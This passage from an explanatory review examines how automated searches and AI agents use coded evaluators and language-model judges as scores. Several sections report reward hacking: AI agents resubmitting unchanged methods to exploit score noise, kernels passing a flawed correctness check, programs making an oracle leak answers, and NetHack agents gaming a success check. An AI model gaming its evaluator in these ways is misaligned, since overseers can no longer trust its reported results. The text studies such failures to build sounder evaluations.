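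The AI researcher Jason Wei made a similar list in a 2025 blog post, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. His "law" holds that the easier it is to verify solutions to a task, the easier it is to train an AI system to solve it. He considers a task easy to verify if people agree on what a good solution is and the check is fast, can be run on many solutions at once, tracks quality closely, and can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. AlphaEvolve is one of his main examples.

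Wei's law is a rule of thumb that fits the systems in the earlier sections well. It is less useful for judging validity, because "low noise" in his list covers both random error and a systematic difference between the check and real quality. Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to verify by preparing an answer key or test cases beforehand. This preparation usually takes a good deal of work.

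### Selecting for general ability

A defender of fixed evaluators could reasonably object that the gait example uses a narrow F. Evolution also selected for something narrow, reproductive success, and produced curiosity and play. If F covers enough different situations, perhaps it can select objectives that are useful almost anywhere.

The best evidence for this comes from *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh et al., *Nature*, 2025). Oh and colleagues searched for a learning rule, the procedure by which an agent updates its policy and predictions from experience. They represented the rule as a neural network, so no language model wrote it. Many agents learned with the rule in many environments, and the researchers adjusted the network to increase the reward those agents collected. Satinder Singh, of the grid-world experiments, also co-wrote this paper.

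A rule discovered on 57 Atari games beat the existing rules on that benchmark. It also outperformed leading hand-designed algorithms on ProcGen, a set of games not used in the search. The search, rather than the researchers, determined what the agents predicted besides the usual quantities. These extra predictions were kept because they helped the agents earn more reward.

Oh and colleagues specified total reward across many games as the objective, and their search found a learning rule that people had not managed to design. This result rules out any claim that a fixed evaluator can only return what its author already had in mind. But every environment came with its own reward function. The discovered rule is a general method for pursuing a reward, and it has nothing to learn from where nobody has defined one.

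A broader F also leaves fewer ties. If the humanoid has to run on slopes, on ice and while someone pushes it, the hopping agent may fall more often. In that case the search would choose upright running, even though no one wrote "upright" into F. More tests of this kind would not select a gait that looks natural to people unless it also helped the robot stay up.

Chen and colleagues also found that using several benchmarks helped. Each of their searches used three to five benchmarks for one fault, and when they used only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

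### Proof checking since 2023

Theorem proving was outside FunSearch's scope in 2023, although machines could already check proofs. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or program writes the proof in a formal language, and a small, trusted checker verifies every step quickly, with the same result every time. Of the five properties, theorem proving lacked only graded feedback, since a proof with one wrong step fails just as a proof that is wrong throughout does.

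AlphaProof, the Google DeepMind system that formalised one of AlphaEvolve's results, gets round this by training on a very large number of formal statements of varying difficulty. The checker still passes or fails each attempt, but the share of statements proved gives a graded score, so a system that proves 30% is measurably better than one that proves 20%. AlphaProof can also train on easier variants of a hard problem and work up to it.

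The checker confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement matches what the mathematician meant. The checker also doesn't score whether the theorem was worth proving. Li (2026) makes a similar distinction in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, arguing that formal checkers and program tests give AI-generated results much stronger support, but only for the claim that a result meets the stated constraints. A wider claim about science or mechanism needs other evidence.

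### Alignment failures with scores, research without them

Two studies from the summer of 2026 show how much a usable score matters, because both relied on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Chen and colleagues chose ten alignment failures that already had public benchmarks, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks and hallucination. Five agents worked in parallel on each failure. They read the literature, wrote training methods and tried them on small open models, with about 30 minutes on one GPU per method. A separate evaluator scored the trained model on each benchmark by the share of the possible improvement it had achieved:

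closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 on a benchmark has closed half the gap to 1. The search maximised the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks, which is zero if any score fails to improve. Shares of 0.6, 0.6 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.4 but a geometric mean of 0, so a method couldn't win by doing well on only some of the benchmarks. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

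Scores rose on all ten failures. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers then ran Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through adversarial conversations. The selected methods beat the baseline at almost every failure and conversation length, including on models up to 4.7 times as large. Petri is the stricter test because the researchers had used the hidden benchmark to choose which leading methods to audit.

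Twenty-eight researchers with experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat this as a direct comparison. They also started 30 searches from the human ideas, which did about as well as 30 searches without them.

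In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. The search optimised Petri scores directly. After training on about 2,400 examples, the model reached 65%, against 72% for the released model. That is impressive for so little data, but the result covers only the ten failures the audit measured.

Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score from noise. One of these resubmissions reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the 39 attempts became a reported method.

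In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.8 a goal with no such score. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, one about the personas of language models and one about detecting changes in tabular data. An agent had six days and $3,000 of model use to write its own paper on each question. The original authors graded the results on a scale from 1 to 6, giving one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

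The agents handled the engineering well, reviewing the literature, repairing broken GPU machines and running hundreds of experiments. Their early hypotheses resembled those of the human authors, and the authors found a few minor results interesting. But the agents dropped their ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

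The agents did have reviews from language models. Over fifteen rounds of revision, their own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the research. Kirgis and colleagues suggest a gap between generating research and verifying it, in which case a reliable reviewer could serve as a training signal. But because both papers were bad, they can't tell whether this reviewer recognised bad papers or would have rejected any paper.

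The two studies differ in more than whether they had a score. Kirgis and colleagues had only two papers, and the graders, who had already answered the same questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written them. A repeat on one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced similar failures, which makes a fault in the setup less likely. The number of attempts also differed greatly, partly because papers take longer to grade. An evaluator can score 150 trained models in a couple of days, while an author may need days to review a single paper.

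How much this limits AI development depends on how much of it needs open-ended research and how much consists of improving a known metric, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know the split. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that many important tasks in alignment research are hard to supervise. Automated work on those tasks could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, leaving developers confident in a system they had failed to align.

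Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to such tasks. Some failures have no benchmark for the agents to optimise, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to write a test. Others may appear only during days of autonomous work, which would make each score slow and expensive to obtain. Among other things, they propose a tool that builds an evaluation from a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure, though someone would still have to notice the failure first.

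## Errors in coded evaluators and how searches exploit them

A coded evaluator can be fast, use little compute and give repeatable scores that are still wrong. Its programmer may leave out something that matters, or the code may compute a different number from the one the programmer intended. A candidate may also fit the test cases so closely that it fails on others. Someone who tries a few dozen solutions by hand might never encounter these errors. A search that scores thousands of candidates and selects those with the highest scores is much more likely to find them, because it keeps a candidate that scores well through an error as readily as one that is really better.

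Georgiev and colleagues saw searches exploit evaluator errors often enough in their 67 mathematical problems that they named the behavior the "cheating phenomenon". They list the choice of verifier (their word for the evaluator) among the things that most affect the quality of results.

### What the score leaves out

The KernelBench benchmark tests language models on writing kernels, short programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU). Its evaluator checks that a kernel's output is correct and measures how long it takes. The benchmark was meant to elicit new low-level code, but the score didn't require any. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes candidates that called existing library routines, and others that included a new kernel but never ran it. These candidates passed the evaluator's check because their output was correct. In response, the lab changed its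 tasks and tests and published a guideline for judging whether a claimed speed-up makes sense.

Georgiev and colleagues had a similar problem with a guessing game in which AlphaEvolve had to write a program that identifies hidden mathematical functions. A correct guess earned 1,000 units, looking up the function's value at one point used 1 unit, and asking an "oracle" a question used 10. The oracle was a cheap language model that had access to the function and was instructed to answer only simple questions. The researchers wanted programs that worked out the function from well-chosen questions, but the score counted correct guesses regardless of how the program obtained them. The best programs worded their questions so that the oracle revealed the function in its reply.

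The researchers then limited the oracle to "yes" and "no", and treated any other reply as "yes". This stopped the leak, but the cheap model often answered wrongly, and a short answer gave the program less information. The resulting programs still beat those that couldn't ask questions, though they were less reliable than the researchers had hoped. A better model would have been too expensive, because scoring one program took hundreds of calls to the oracle.

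Some omissions are easy to predict. In one problem, the search looked for a counterexample to a conjectured inequality that constant functions satisfy with equality. It could get very close to a counterexample by proposing nearly constant functions, then make no further progress. Georgiev and colleagues therefore added a penalty for these functions. The search still found no counterexample, which may mean that the conjecture is true.

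### When the code computes the wrong number

Another problem was to draw the curve that gives the lowest possible triangle density of a graph for each edge density. A graph is a set of points with edges joining some of them. Its edge density is the share of possible edges that are present, and its triangle density is the share of all triples of points in which every pair is joined.

AlphaEvolve proposed 100 graphs at a time. The evaluator plotted each graph as a point, joined neighbouring points with straight lines and returned the area underneath, which the search tried to minimise. The area soon fell below that under the true curve, which a mathematician had already worked out and proved optimal, so the researchers could tell at once that something was wrong.

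The error came from joining the points with straight lines. One graph has an edge density of 0.5 and no triangles, and another has an edge density of 0.667 and a triangle density of 0.222. At an edge density of 0.6, the line between them gives a triangle density of 0.133, but no large graph with that edge density can have a triangle density below about 0.142. The true curve bulges above the line, and AlphaEvolve had spaced its points to make the area between the curve and the lines as large as possible.

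The new evaluator relied on the facts that the lowest possible triangle density never falls as the edge density rises, and that it rises at most three times as fast. Each point therefore gives an upper bound on the true curve. This bound is flat to the left of the point and rises with a slope of 3 to its right. In the example, the first graph gives a bound of 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 at an edge density of 0.6, and the second gives 0.222. The evaluator uses the lower bound, 0.222. That is much too high, but because the evaluator never underestimates the curve, no set of graphs can score better than the true optimum. With this score, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve.

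Numerical approximation caused a similar failure in the first problem the researchers tried. It asked for a function f that makes the smallest value of

∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx, for t between 0 and 1,

as large as possible compared with the square of f's total area. Mathematicians had already proved that this ratio can't exceed 0.411. The evaluator estimated the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve was free to propose any function. It always ended up with a highly irregular one that received an impossibly high score.

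For example, suppose an evaluator estimates the area under a curve from its height at 100 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. A curve that is zero except for a spike of height 1 and width 0.0001 at each of those points has an area of 0.01. But the evaluator measures a height of 1 at every point, so it returns an area of 1.

Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only step functions with bounded heights and a fixed step width. For such functions, the integral above is linear between consecutive multiples of the step width, so code can find its minimum without sampling error. The restriction rules out smooth functions, but many narrow steps can approximate them. On a related problem, their best result used 50,000 steps.

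### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, Sakana AI, one of the groups behind DiscoPOP, announced a system that writes faster GPU code. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) used the 250 tasks in KernelBench, each an operation written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Language models translated each operation into a kernel, a program that runs on the GPU, written in CUDA, the language for programming NVIDIA's GPUs. An evolutionary search then tried to make the kernel faster. The evaluator compared each kernel's output with PyTorch's, allowing for small rounding differences, and timed the kernels that passed.

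The reported speed-ups depend a lot on the comparison:

| Comparison | Tasks at least as fast | Median speed-up, those tasks | Median speed-up, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PyTorch | 186 of 250 | 1.52 | 1.34 |
| PyTorch's own compiler | 149 of 250 | 2.24 | 1.49 |

The paper's abstract gives a speedup of 1.52, which excludes every task where the search failed to match PyTorch. On complete neural networks, the median kernel ran at 0.92 times the speed of the compiler's version. The paper also reported a few operations running at least 50 times faster.

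Sakana AI publicly claimed even larger speed-ups, of 10 to 100 times. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), a news report updated on 24 February, four days after the date on the paper, outside analysts could not confirm the speed-ups. Sakana AI then acknowledged that its search had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluator, which let some kernels bypass the correctness check.

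*KernelBench v0.1* lists a pattern that sounds similar, in which the kernel does nothing and the evaluator accepts the contents of reused memory as the kernel's output. A kernel that does nothing is also extremely fast, so this flaw can produce both a passing mark and a record time.

The exploit casts doubt on the count of 186 tasks and the medians as well as the largest speed-ups, because they all depend on the same correctness check. Each new prompt included up to five kernels that had passed the check, and the search stored successful ones in an archive for use on other tasks. A kernel that passed because of a flaw in the check could therefore also become a model for later ones.

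A rough calculation can catch the worst cases without anyone inspecting the code. If a GPU can read 3 terabytes of memory per second, an operation that has to read 3 gigabytes of input needs at least a millisecond. A kernel that finishes in a fiftieth of that time can't have read all its input. This check only catches impossibly fast results, though, and a kernel that skips a tenth of the work may look like an ordinary improvement.

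Sakana AI's follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, says that earlier benchmarks had exploitable loopholes and too little variety in their test conditions. It introduces a replacement, robust-kbench, with more varied conditions. Language models also screen kernels for errors before the hardware tests, which saves GPU time. The abstract still reports kernels that beat PyTorch in practical applications, but it no longer leads with a speedup factor.

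### Fitting the test cases

An evaluator can measure the right thing correctly and still test too few situations. Georgiev and colleagues tried a problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover an n × n grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and each column. When n is a perfect square, the minimum is n + 2√n − 3. For n = 36, that is 45 tiles, compared with 70 for the obvious construction.

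In an AlphaEvolve search for optimal tilings, the prompt asked for a method that works for every n, but the evaluator tested only perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found a program that produces the optimal tiling for all perfect squares but only sometimes for other sizes. The researchers expected this, since results on other sizes did not affect the score, and they suggest testing on all n as a next experiment.

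An evaluator's error is harder to notice when every test case is too small. Another problem was to find sets of N numbers with as few distinct sums and products as possible, where sums and products are replaced by their remainders after division by a prime. In the best known constructions, the larger of the two counts is about N^1.5. For primes near a billion, AlphaEvolve found sets where it was slightly lower, which looked like a better growth rate. Deep Think and the researchers then worked out how the program built its sets. They concluded that the advantage came from the small size of the examples and would become negligible for larger ones.

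Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CVEvolve*, followed this kind of overfitting round by round. Their system, from Argonne National Laboratory, searches for programs that process scientific images. After each round, a separate agent tests the new program on held-out images that the searching agent never sees. They ran it on four tasks:

| Task | Images for scoring | Held-out images | What happened |
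|---|---|---|---|
| Aligning X-ray images | About 728 pairs | About 81 pairs | Nearly equal errors, 0.11 and 0.12 |
| Finding bright spots in a diffraction image | 1 | 1 | Held-out score peaked at round 5 and fell sharply after round 9 |
| Separating rings from spots | 5 | 2 | Best held-out score at round 16 of 40 |
| Aligning images from two cameras | 15 pairs | 5 pairs | Best held-out scores came before round 4 |

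The spot-finding task is the clearest case. It is scored by F1, which combines the share of detections that are real with the share of real spots detected. On the image used in the search, F1 kept rising until it was almost 1, so anyone choosing by that score alone would have picked one of the last programs. Du and colleagues instead chose the program from round 5, which scored 0.788 on the held-out image, compared with 0.298 for the baseline.

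None of these spot-finding programs was a trained neural network. They overfitted because the agent added steps and settings that suited one image. The later programs failed on the second image even though both images were halves of the same scan, which the researchers had split. The drop might have been even larger on a different sample.

The problem almost disappeared with hundreds of image pairs, as in the first task. In that task, the error of OpenEvolve, the open-source version of AlphaEvolve, also rose only slightly on the held-out pairs, from 0.20 to 0.23.

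### Overfitting by hand

People who design rewards by trial and error run the same kind of search, but more slowly. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this process in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, which is also the source of the survey that the Eureka paper cites. Their computer experiments showed that a reward function can be overfitted to one learning algorithm and its settings, so that it works less well with another. They found similar overfitting when they observed experts designing rewards for a version of the grid world with food and water.

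The experts also tended to judge each situation separately and give it a reward that matched how good it seemed. A learning algorithm maximises the total reward over time, so rewards that look sensible individually can together specify the wrong task. Suppose a designer gives a reward of 1 per step when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 when it is only hungry, and 0 when it is thirsty. A hungry agent at the water walks 10 steps to the food, eats for 5 steps, and walks 10 steps back while thirsty, for a total reward of 5 + 5 + 0 = 10. An agent that stays at the water and keeps drinking never eats, but it gets 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 in the same time.

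Language models didn't create these problems, then, but they do make it cheap to try far more candidates against the same test.

### How luck inflates the best score

Even a valid evaluator gives a misleading result if its scores are noisy and the search reports the highest one. Take the robot hand that stands a cup upright, and suppose that every candidate reward produces a policy with a true success rate of 0.70. The evaluator runs 100 episodes per policy. The measured rate then has a standard deviation of

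σ = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.046

The best of N such scores is on average about 0.70 + σ·e(N), where e(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.77 for 16 draws and 2.97 for 400. With a small correction because success rates aren't exactly normal, the expected best scores are:

| Candidates | 100 episodes each | 400 episodes each | Average on retesting |
|---|---|---|---|
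| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 16 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 400 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

A search over 400 equally good candidates would appear to raise the success rate from 0.70 to 0.83. Running four times as many episodes only halves the error.

In practice, some candidates are better than others. If their true rates vary around 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.03, and each is tested on 100 episodes, the top scorer among 400 candidates scores about 0.85. Its true rate is about 0.75 on average, so only about a third of the apparent gain from selection is real.

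Retesting the winner on new episodes removes this bias, which is why the five new training runs for each final Eureka reward matter. The best-scoring loss in the DiscoPOP search may also have scored well by luck, since it fell behind DPO on a second benchmark. Agents can also exploit the noise on purpose. In the alignment searches by Chen and colleagues, some agents did this by resubmitting unchanged methods.

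### Repairs and their costs

Exact calculation removes rounding and sampling errors, but it is slow. For a problem about where a function last changes sign, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast evaluator that used rounded numbers with a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. One compromise is to search with the fast evaluator and check the best candidates with the exact one, but the search may then spend most of its time on candidates that the exact check will reject.

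A strict evaluator can also lower the score of a good candidate. A three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem asks for the largest object that can pass through a corridor with two turns. Standard geometry software accumulated errors over thousands of steps and often failed. The researchers instead divided the object into small cells, moved it in tiny steps, and counted only the cells that certainly stayed inside the corridor throughout. This method guarantees a volume of at least 1.81 for AlphaEvolve's best object, which they estimate at 1.84. The guaranteed volume is still a record, since the two earlier designs had estimated volumes of 1.74 and 1.77.

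A hidden test set leaves less data for the search, and a small one gives noisy scores. In the two-camera task, the program from round 1 had the lowest held-out error, but Du and colleagues didn't trust a result from five image pairs. They chose the program from round 3, whose errors on the search and held-out sets were low and similar. That judgement seems reasonable, but it doesn't provide a general rule. Choosing by held-out score also brings back some of the selection bias. The spot-finding score of 0.788 belongs to the program that did best on the held-out image, so an unbiased figure would need a third image.

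Several metrics can cover more of what people want, but someone has to decide how to combine them. To separate rings from spots, Du and colleagues used

score = 0.3 × overlap for rings + 0.7 × overlap for spots

where overlap measures the agreement between the program's labels and a person's. They gave spots more weight because spots cover less of the image. A program that gains 0.10 on spots and loses 0.20 on rings scores 0.01 higher, so the search would prefer it. A minimum for each metric would prevent such trades, but it would also reject some candidates that people might accept.

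Isolating the evaluator prevents a candidate from reading the answers or interfering with the scoring. CVEvolve copies the held-out images into a temporary workspace, runs the test there and deletes them afterwards. The separation isn't complete, because the searching agent writes the instructions for running its own program, and the testing agent can repair a command that doesn't work. The searching agent also writes the evaluator used during the search, based on the user's description of the metric. This saves scientists from programming one, but an error in that code would affect every later round, so someone should still read it.

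Human inspection can catch errors that nobody thought to test for. Du and colleagues point out that two programs can have similar scores even though one leaves false detections or distortions that are obvious in the image. People can't look at every candidate, so they mostly check the winners, and by then the search may have spent many rounds exploiting a flaw.

People can also be wrong about what the score should be. In a problem about the roots of polynomials, Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew which pairs of constants make a certain inequality true, and used AlphaEvolve to try to confirm this by ruling out all other pairs. The region that remained was slightly larger than they expected. The evaluator was correct, but the researchers had overlooked the consequences of their own condition that the roots add up to zero. They conjectured two new inequalities from the result, which another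 mathematician later proved.

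## What language-model judges make gradable

Better code can fix many of these errors, but only if someone can define a good result in code. To grade a doctor's explanation or a folded cloth, a developer may have to use a language-model judge instead and turn its verdicts into numbers.

### From verdicts to numbers

The simplest way to get a score from a language model is to ask for a grade, as Lu and colleagues did with GPT-4 in the DiscoPOP search. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) use such grades as a baseline. Their judge rates each answer from 1 to 10, and they rescale the rating to between 0 and 1. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gets a direct score without a written verdict. It uses CLIP, a model that turns both images and sentences into lists of numbers. The reward is the similarity between the current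 image and a sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling".

The judge can also compare two candidates and pick the better one. The Bradley–Terry model from the DPO derivation uses these choices to give each candidate a strength. The gap between two strengths is the logarithm of the odds that the judge picks one candidate over the other. If the judge picks A over B 75% of the time, A's strength exceeds B's by ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. If it picks B over C 60% of the time, B's strength exceeds C's by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Adding the two gaps gives a prediction that A beats C in 82% of comparisons. Adding the same number to every strength changes none of these predictions, so the strengths rank the candidates but don't measure whether any of them is good.

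A rubric splits the judgement into smaller questions. The judge checks each item, and the score is

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

where c_j is 1 if the answer meets item j and 0 if it doesn't, and w_j is the item's weight. One question in the data of Gunjal and colleagues asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis, an excess of acid in the blood, should get in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 units. The reference answer recommends only about 150 at first, because rapid correction is risky.

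Suppose answer A calculates 780 correctly, says the condition needs care, and then recommends the whole dose. Answer B recommends 150 and explains the risk, but shows no calculation.

| Rubric item | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains why the first dose is partial | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
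| Uses the patient's data correctly | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Interprets the patient's base deficit | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoids the pitfall of ignoring overcorrection | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total, out of 5.3 | | 2.7 | 2.6 |

A, the answer with the risky dose, wins with a score of 0.51 to B's 0.49. The full wording of the item on calculation steps also requires a mention of the reduced dose. A strict judge would fail A on that item and lower its score to 0.38, so the ranking depends on how the judge interprets that requirement.

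The score also depends on the weights, which the researchers chose by hand for four labels: essential, important, optional and pitfall. They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating, so that one dangerous error could outweigh several correct steps. This version gave the best results overall.

### Selecting candidates and rewarding behaviour

A judge can score finished candidates in the outer search, or its score can be the reward in inner training. DiscoPOP used GPT-4 in the outer search, to grade models after training, and no model trained on the grades. By the formula given earlier, if the 100 or so losses had been independent samples, choosing the best would have moved the result at most 3.6 nats from the proposer's usual output.

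In inner training, every update makes high-scoring outputs more likely, and the number of judgements is much larger. Gunjal and colleagues sample 16 answers to each of about 20,000 questions, so one pass through the set requires about 320,000 ratings.

A judge might give long answers half a point too much. This bias affects the outer search only if one of the losses happens to produce longer answers. In inner training, the model's answers vary in length and the longer ones get more reward, so the model keeps lengthening its answers until the extra reward runs out or something else stops it.

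Most of the systems below use the judge's score as a reward and have no outer search over objectives. They are good evidence of what a judge can grade, but they don't test how well it would choose among a hundred reward functions.

### Game messages

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used a language-model judge to train agents for NetHack, a dungeon game in which the player explores, collects items and fights monsters. The game shows a short message, such as "The door opens," on 10% to 20% of screens. Llama 2 compared pairs of messages and chose the better one or neither. A small network then learned to predict these choices with the Bradley–Terry model, and its output became the reward. *Motif* reduced the reward for a message each time it reappeared in an episode, to stop agents from repeating one event.

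NetHack already has a coded metric, the game score, but agents trained only on the judge's preferences scored higher than agents trained on the score itself. Klissarov and colleagues attribute this partly to earlier rewards, given for events that tend to lead to progress, such as opening a door. In two tasks, the agent earned a reward only for reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon. Agents trained on that reward alone never succeeded, while agents trained on the judge's preferences made significant progress.

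Changing one sentence of the prompt changed what the agents did. An instruction to prefer agents that maximise their gold led to 106% more gold than a prompt with no information about the game. An instruction to prefer combat led to 150% more kills, and one to prefer going down the dungeon led to 17% more descents.

The hardest task was to find a character called the oracle, deep in the dungeon. Agents trained on the judge's reward and the task reward together succeeded about 30% of the time but almost never left the first level. They learned to kill and eat a yellow mold, which made them hallucinate, and then waited for a nearby monster to look like the oracle. The game's code counted this as success.

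The flaw was in the coded evaluator, but agents trained on the task reward alone never found it. Agents that also received the judge's reward learned to survive long enough to exploit it. When Klissarov and colleagues reworded the judge's prompt without changing its meaning much, the agents went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle.

### Pictures and videos of robots

Code that checks whether a robot has folded a cloth would have to track many points on the fabric. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) instead shows two pictures to a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, and asks which is closer to the goal. The model writes a comparison, then picks a picture or reports no difference. A network learns a reward from these choices, as in Motif.

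Wang and colleagues used the same prompt template for all seven tasks, changing only the sentence that described the goal. The tasks included balancing a pole, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water without spilling. They found that asking the model to compare images worked better than asking it for a score between 0 and 1, which can be noisy and inconsistent, and better than using CLIP similarity. The method needs goals that are visible in an image, such as whether a cup is standing, so it can't judge how hard the robot put the cup down.

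In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models as judges of videos of real robots. Their benchmark has 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot, and each episode has a human-checked progress score from 1 to 5. None of the models did well across all the tasks.

They also trained two small judges, which ranked first and fourth on the benchmark. Public robot recordings show mostly successes, so the researchers created examples of failure by pairing a video with an instruction it didn't satisfy or by cutting the video short. Real robots succeeded more often when trained with the larger judge than with Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, though rewards from people worked better.

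In simulation, Lee and colleagues found that robots learned almost as well from judges trained to give a progress score as from the true reward, but much worse from judges trained to output only "success" or "failure". FunSearch's developers also preferred graded scores.

### Medical answers and writing

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that HealthBench scores an answer by adding up the points for the rubric items it meets, subtracting penalties, and dividing by the total positive points available.

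| How the judge scored answers in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model that had the reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics that a model wrote without help account for 8.1 of the 12 points between the first and last rows. The reference answers, which stand in for expert knowledge, account for the other 3.9. In the main experiments, one generic rubric for all questions did worse than a separate rubric for each, because general criteria such as conciseness miss what a particular question requires.

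*Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) applies rubrics to open-ended writing. For each request, the language model Qwen3-32B lists 15 to 20 qualities of a good text, merges them into 5 to 8, and describes what each range of scores means. A smaller model receives the request and the rubric before it writes. Qwen3-32B then grades the text, and the reward is the share of the available points that the text earns.

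The judge both selects and rewards in this system. For about 15,000 requests, Qwen3-32B writes five texts, and the small model learns to imitate the one with the highest grade. For about 4,000 more, the small model writes its own texts and the grade is its reward. Zhao and colleagues measured each stage on WritingBench, where another language model does the grading:

| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | WritingBench score |
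|---|---|
| None | 0.681 |
| Imitation without rubrics | 0.725 |
| Imitation, with rubrics written in one step | 0.719 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 0.766 |
| Imitation, with rubrics written in stages | 0.816 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 0.863 |

The total gain was 0.182, and 0.135 of it came before the judge's grade was used as a reward. Rubrics written in one step gave no benefit during imitation, so the way the model writes a rubric matters a good deal.

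### Judges alongside a coded score

AlphaEvolve can add a judge's grade for a quality such as simplicity to the scores that steer the search, or it can discard programs that fail the criterion. Discarding is the more cautious choice, because a high grade then can't make up for a low score computed by code. Novikov and colleagues say they have not optimised AlphaEvolve for evaluation by language models, and their tests of its components don't measure the effect of such grades. They suggest that language models could comment on high-level ideas before the system turns them into code.

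DeepEvolve, described in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), reads scientific literature online, proposes several ideas, rates them itself and implements the most promising. It then selects the winning program by a coded score on the scientific task, so a bad rating can waste a round but can't make a low-scoring program win. On predicting the properties of molecules, DeepEvolve raised the score from 0.791 to 0.815, while a search in AlphaEvolve's style without the literature reached 0.797 after 100 rounds. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because DeepEvolve also had a literature search and a debugging agent.

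A judge could also review whole research papers, for which no coded score exists. The automated reviewer in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues rejected every draft, so its pass-or-fail verdicts would have been useless as a fitness function for ranking those drafts. Separate grades for originality and soundness might distinguish them, but adding caveats might raise the soundness grade without improving the research. Before using such a reviewer in a search, researchers could test it on a mix of accepted and rejected human-written papers.

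### The case that judges loosen the limit

A coded evaluator needs new code for each new goal, while a language-model judge may need only a new sentence. For example, GPT-4o-mini graded answers to about 20,000 medical questions, each with its own rubric. Nobody is likely to write a separate grading program for each question.

A judge can also break ties between candidates that a coded metric scores equally. If two gaits are equally fast, a judge told to prefer the more natural one can steer the search toward upright running over hopping, even though nobody has a formula for "natural".

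The judge also doesn't have to be able to do the task. Klissarov and colleagues built Motif on the principle that evaluating is often easier than generating. Llama 2 only compared messages and never chose a move in the game. In Writer-R1, the trained 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.863 on WritingBench, against 0.788 for Qwen3-32B, which had supplied its examples and its grades. The comparison isn't quite fair because the small model had a rubric in its prompt, but the judge's own writing ability evidently didn't limit how well the trained model could write.

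### The case that judges hide the limit

A judge is also a function. Its score for an output y is

F(y) = g(J(θ, p, y))

where J is the verdict of a model with weights θ and prompt p, and g is the rule that turns verdicts into numbers. If θ, p and g stay the same during the search, F is as fixed as a simulator metric. Candidates with equal scores are still tied. Random variation in the verdicts adds noise, but the average score for each output stays the same.

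Writing a new rubric for each request doesn't change this. In Writer-R1, Qwen3-32B writes every rubric by the same procedure, and each one stays fixed during training, so the whole process is a single function of the request and the text.

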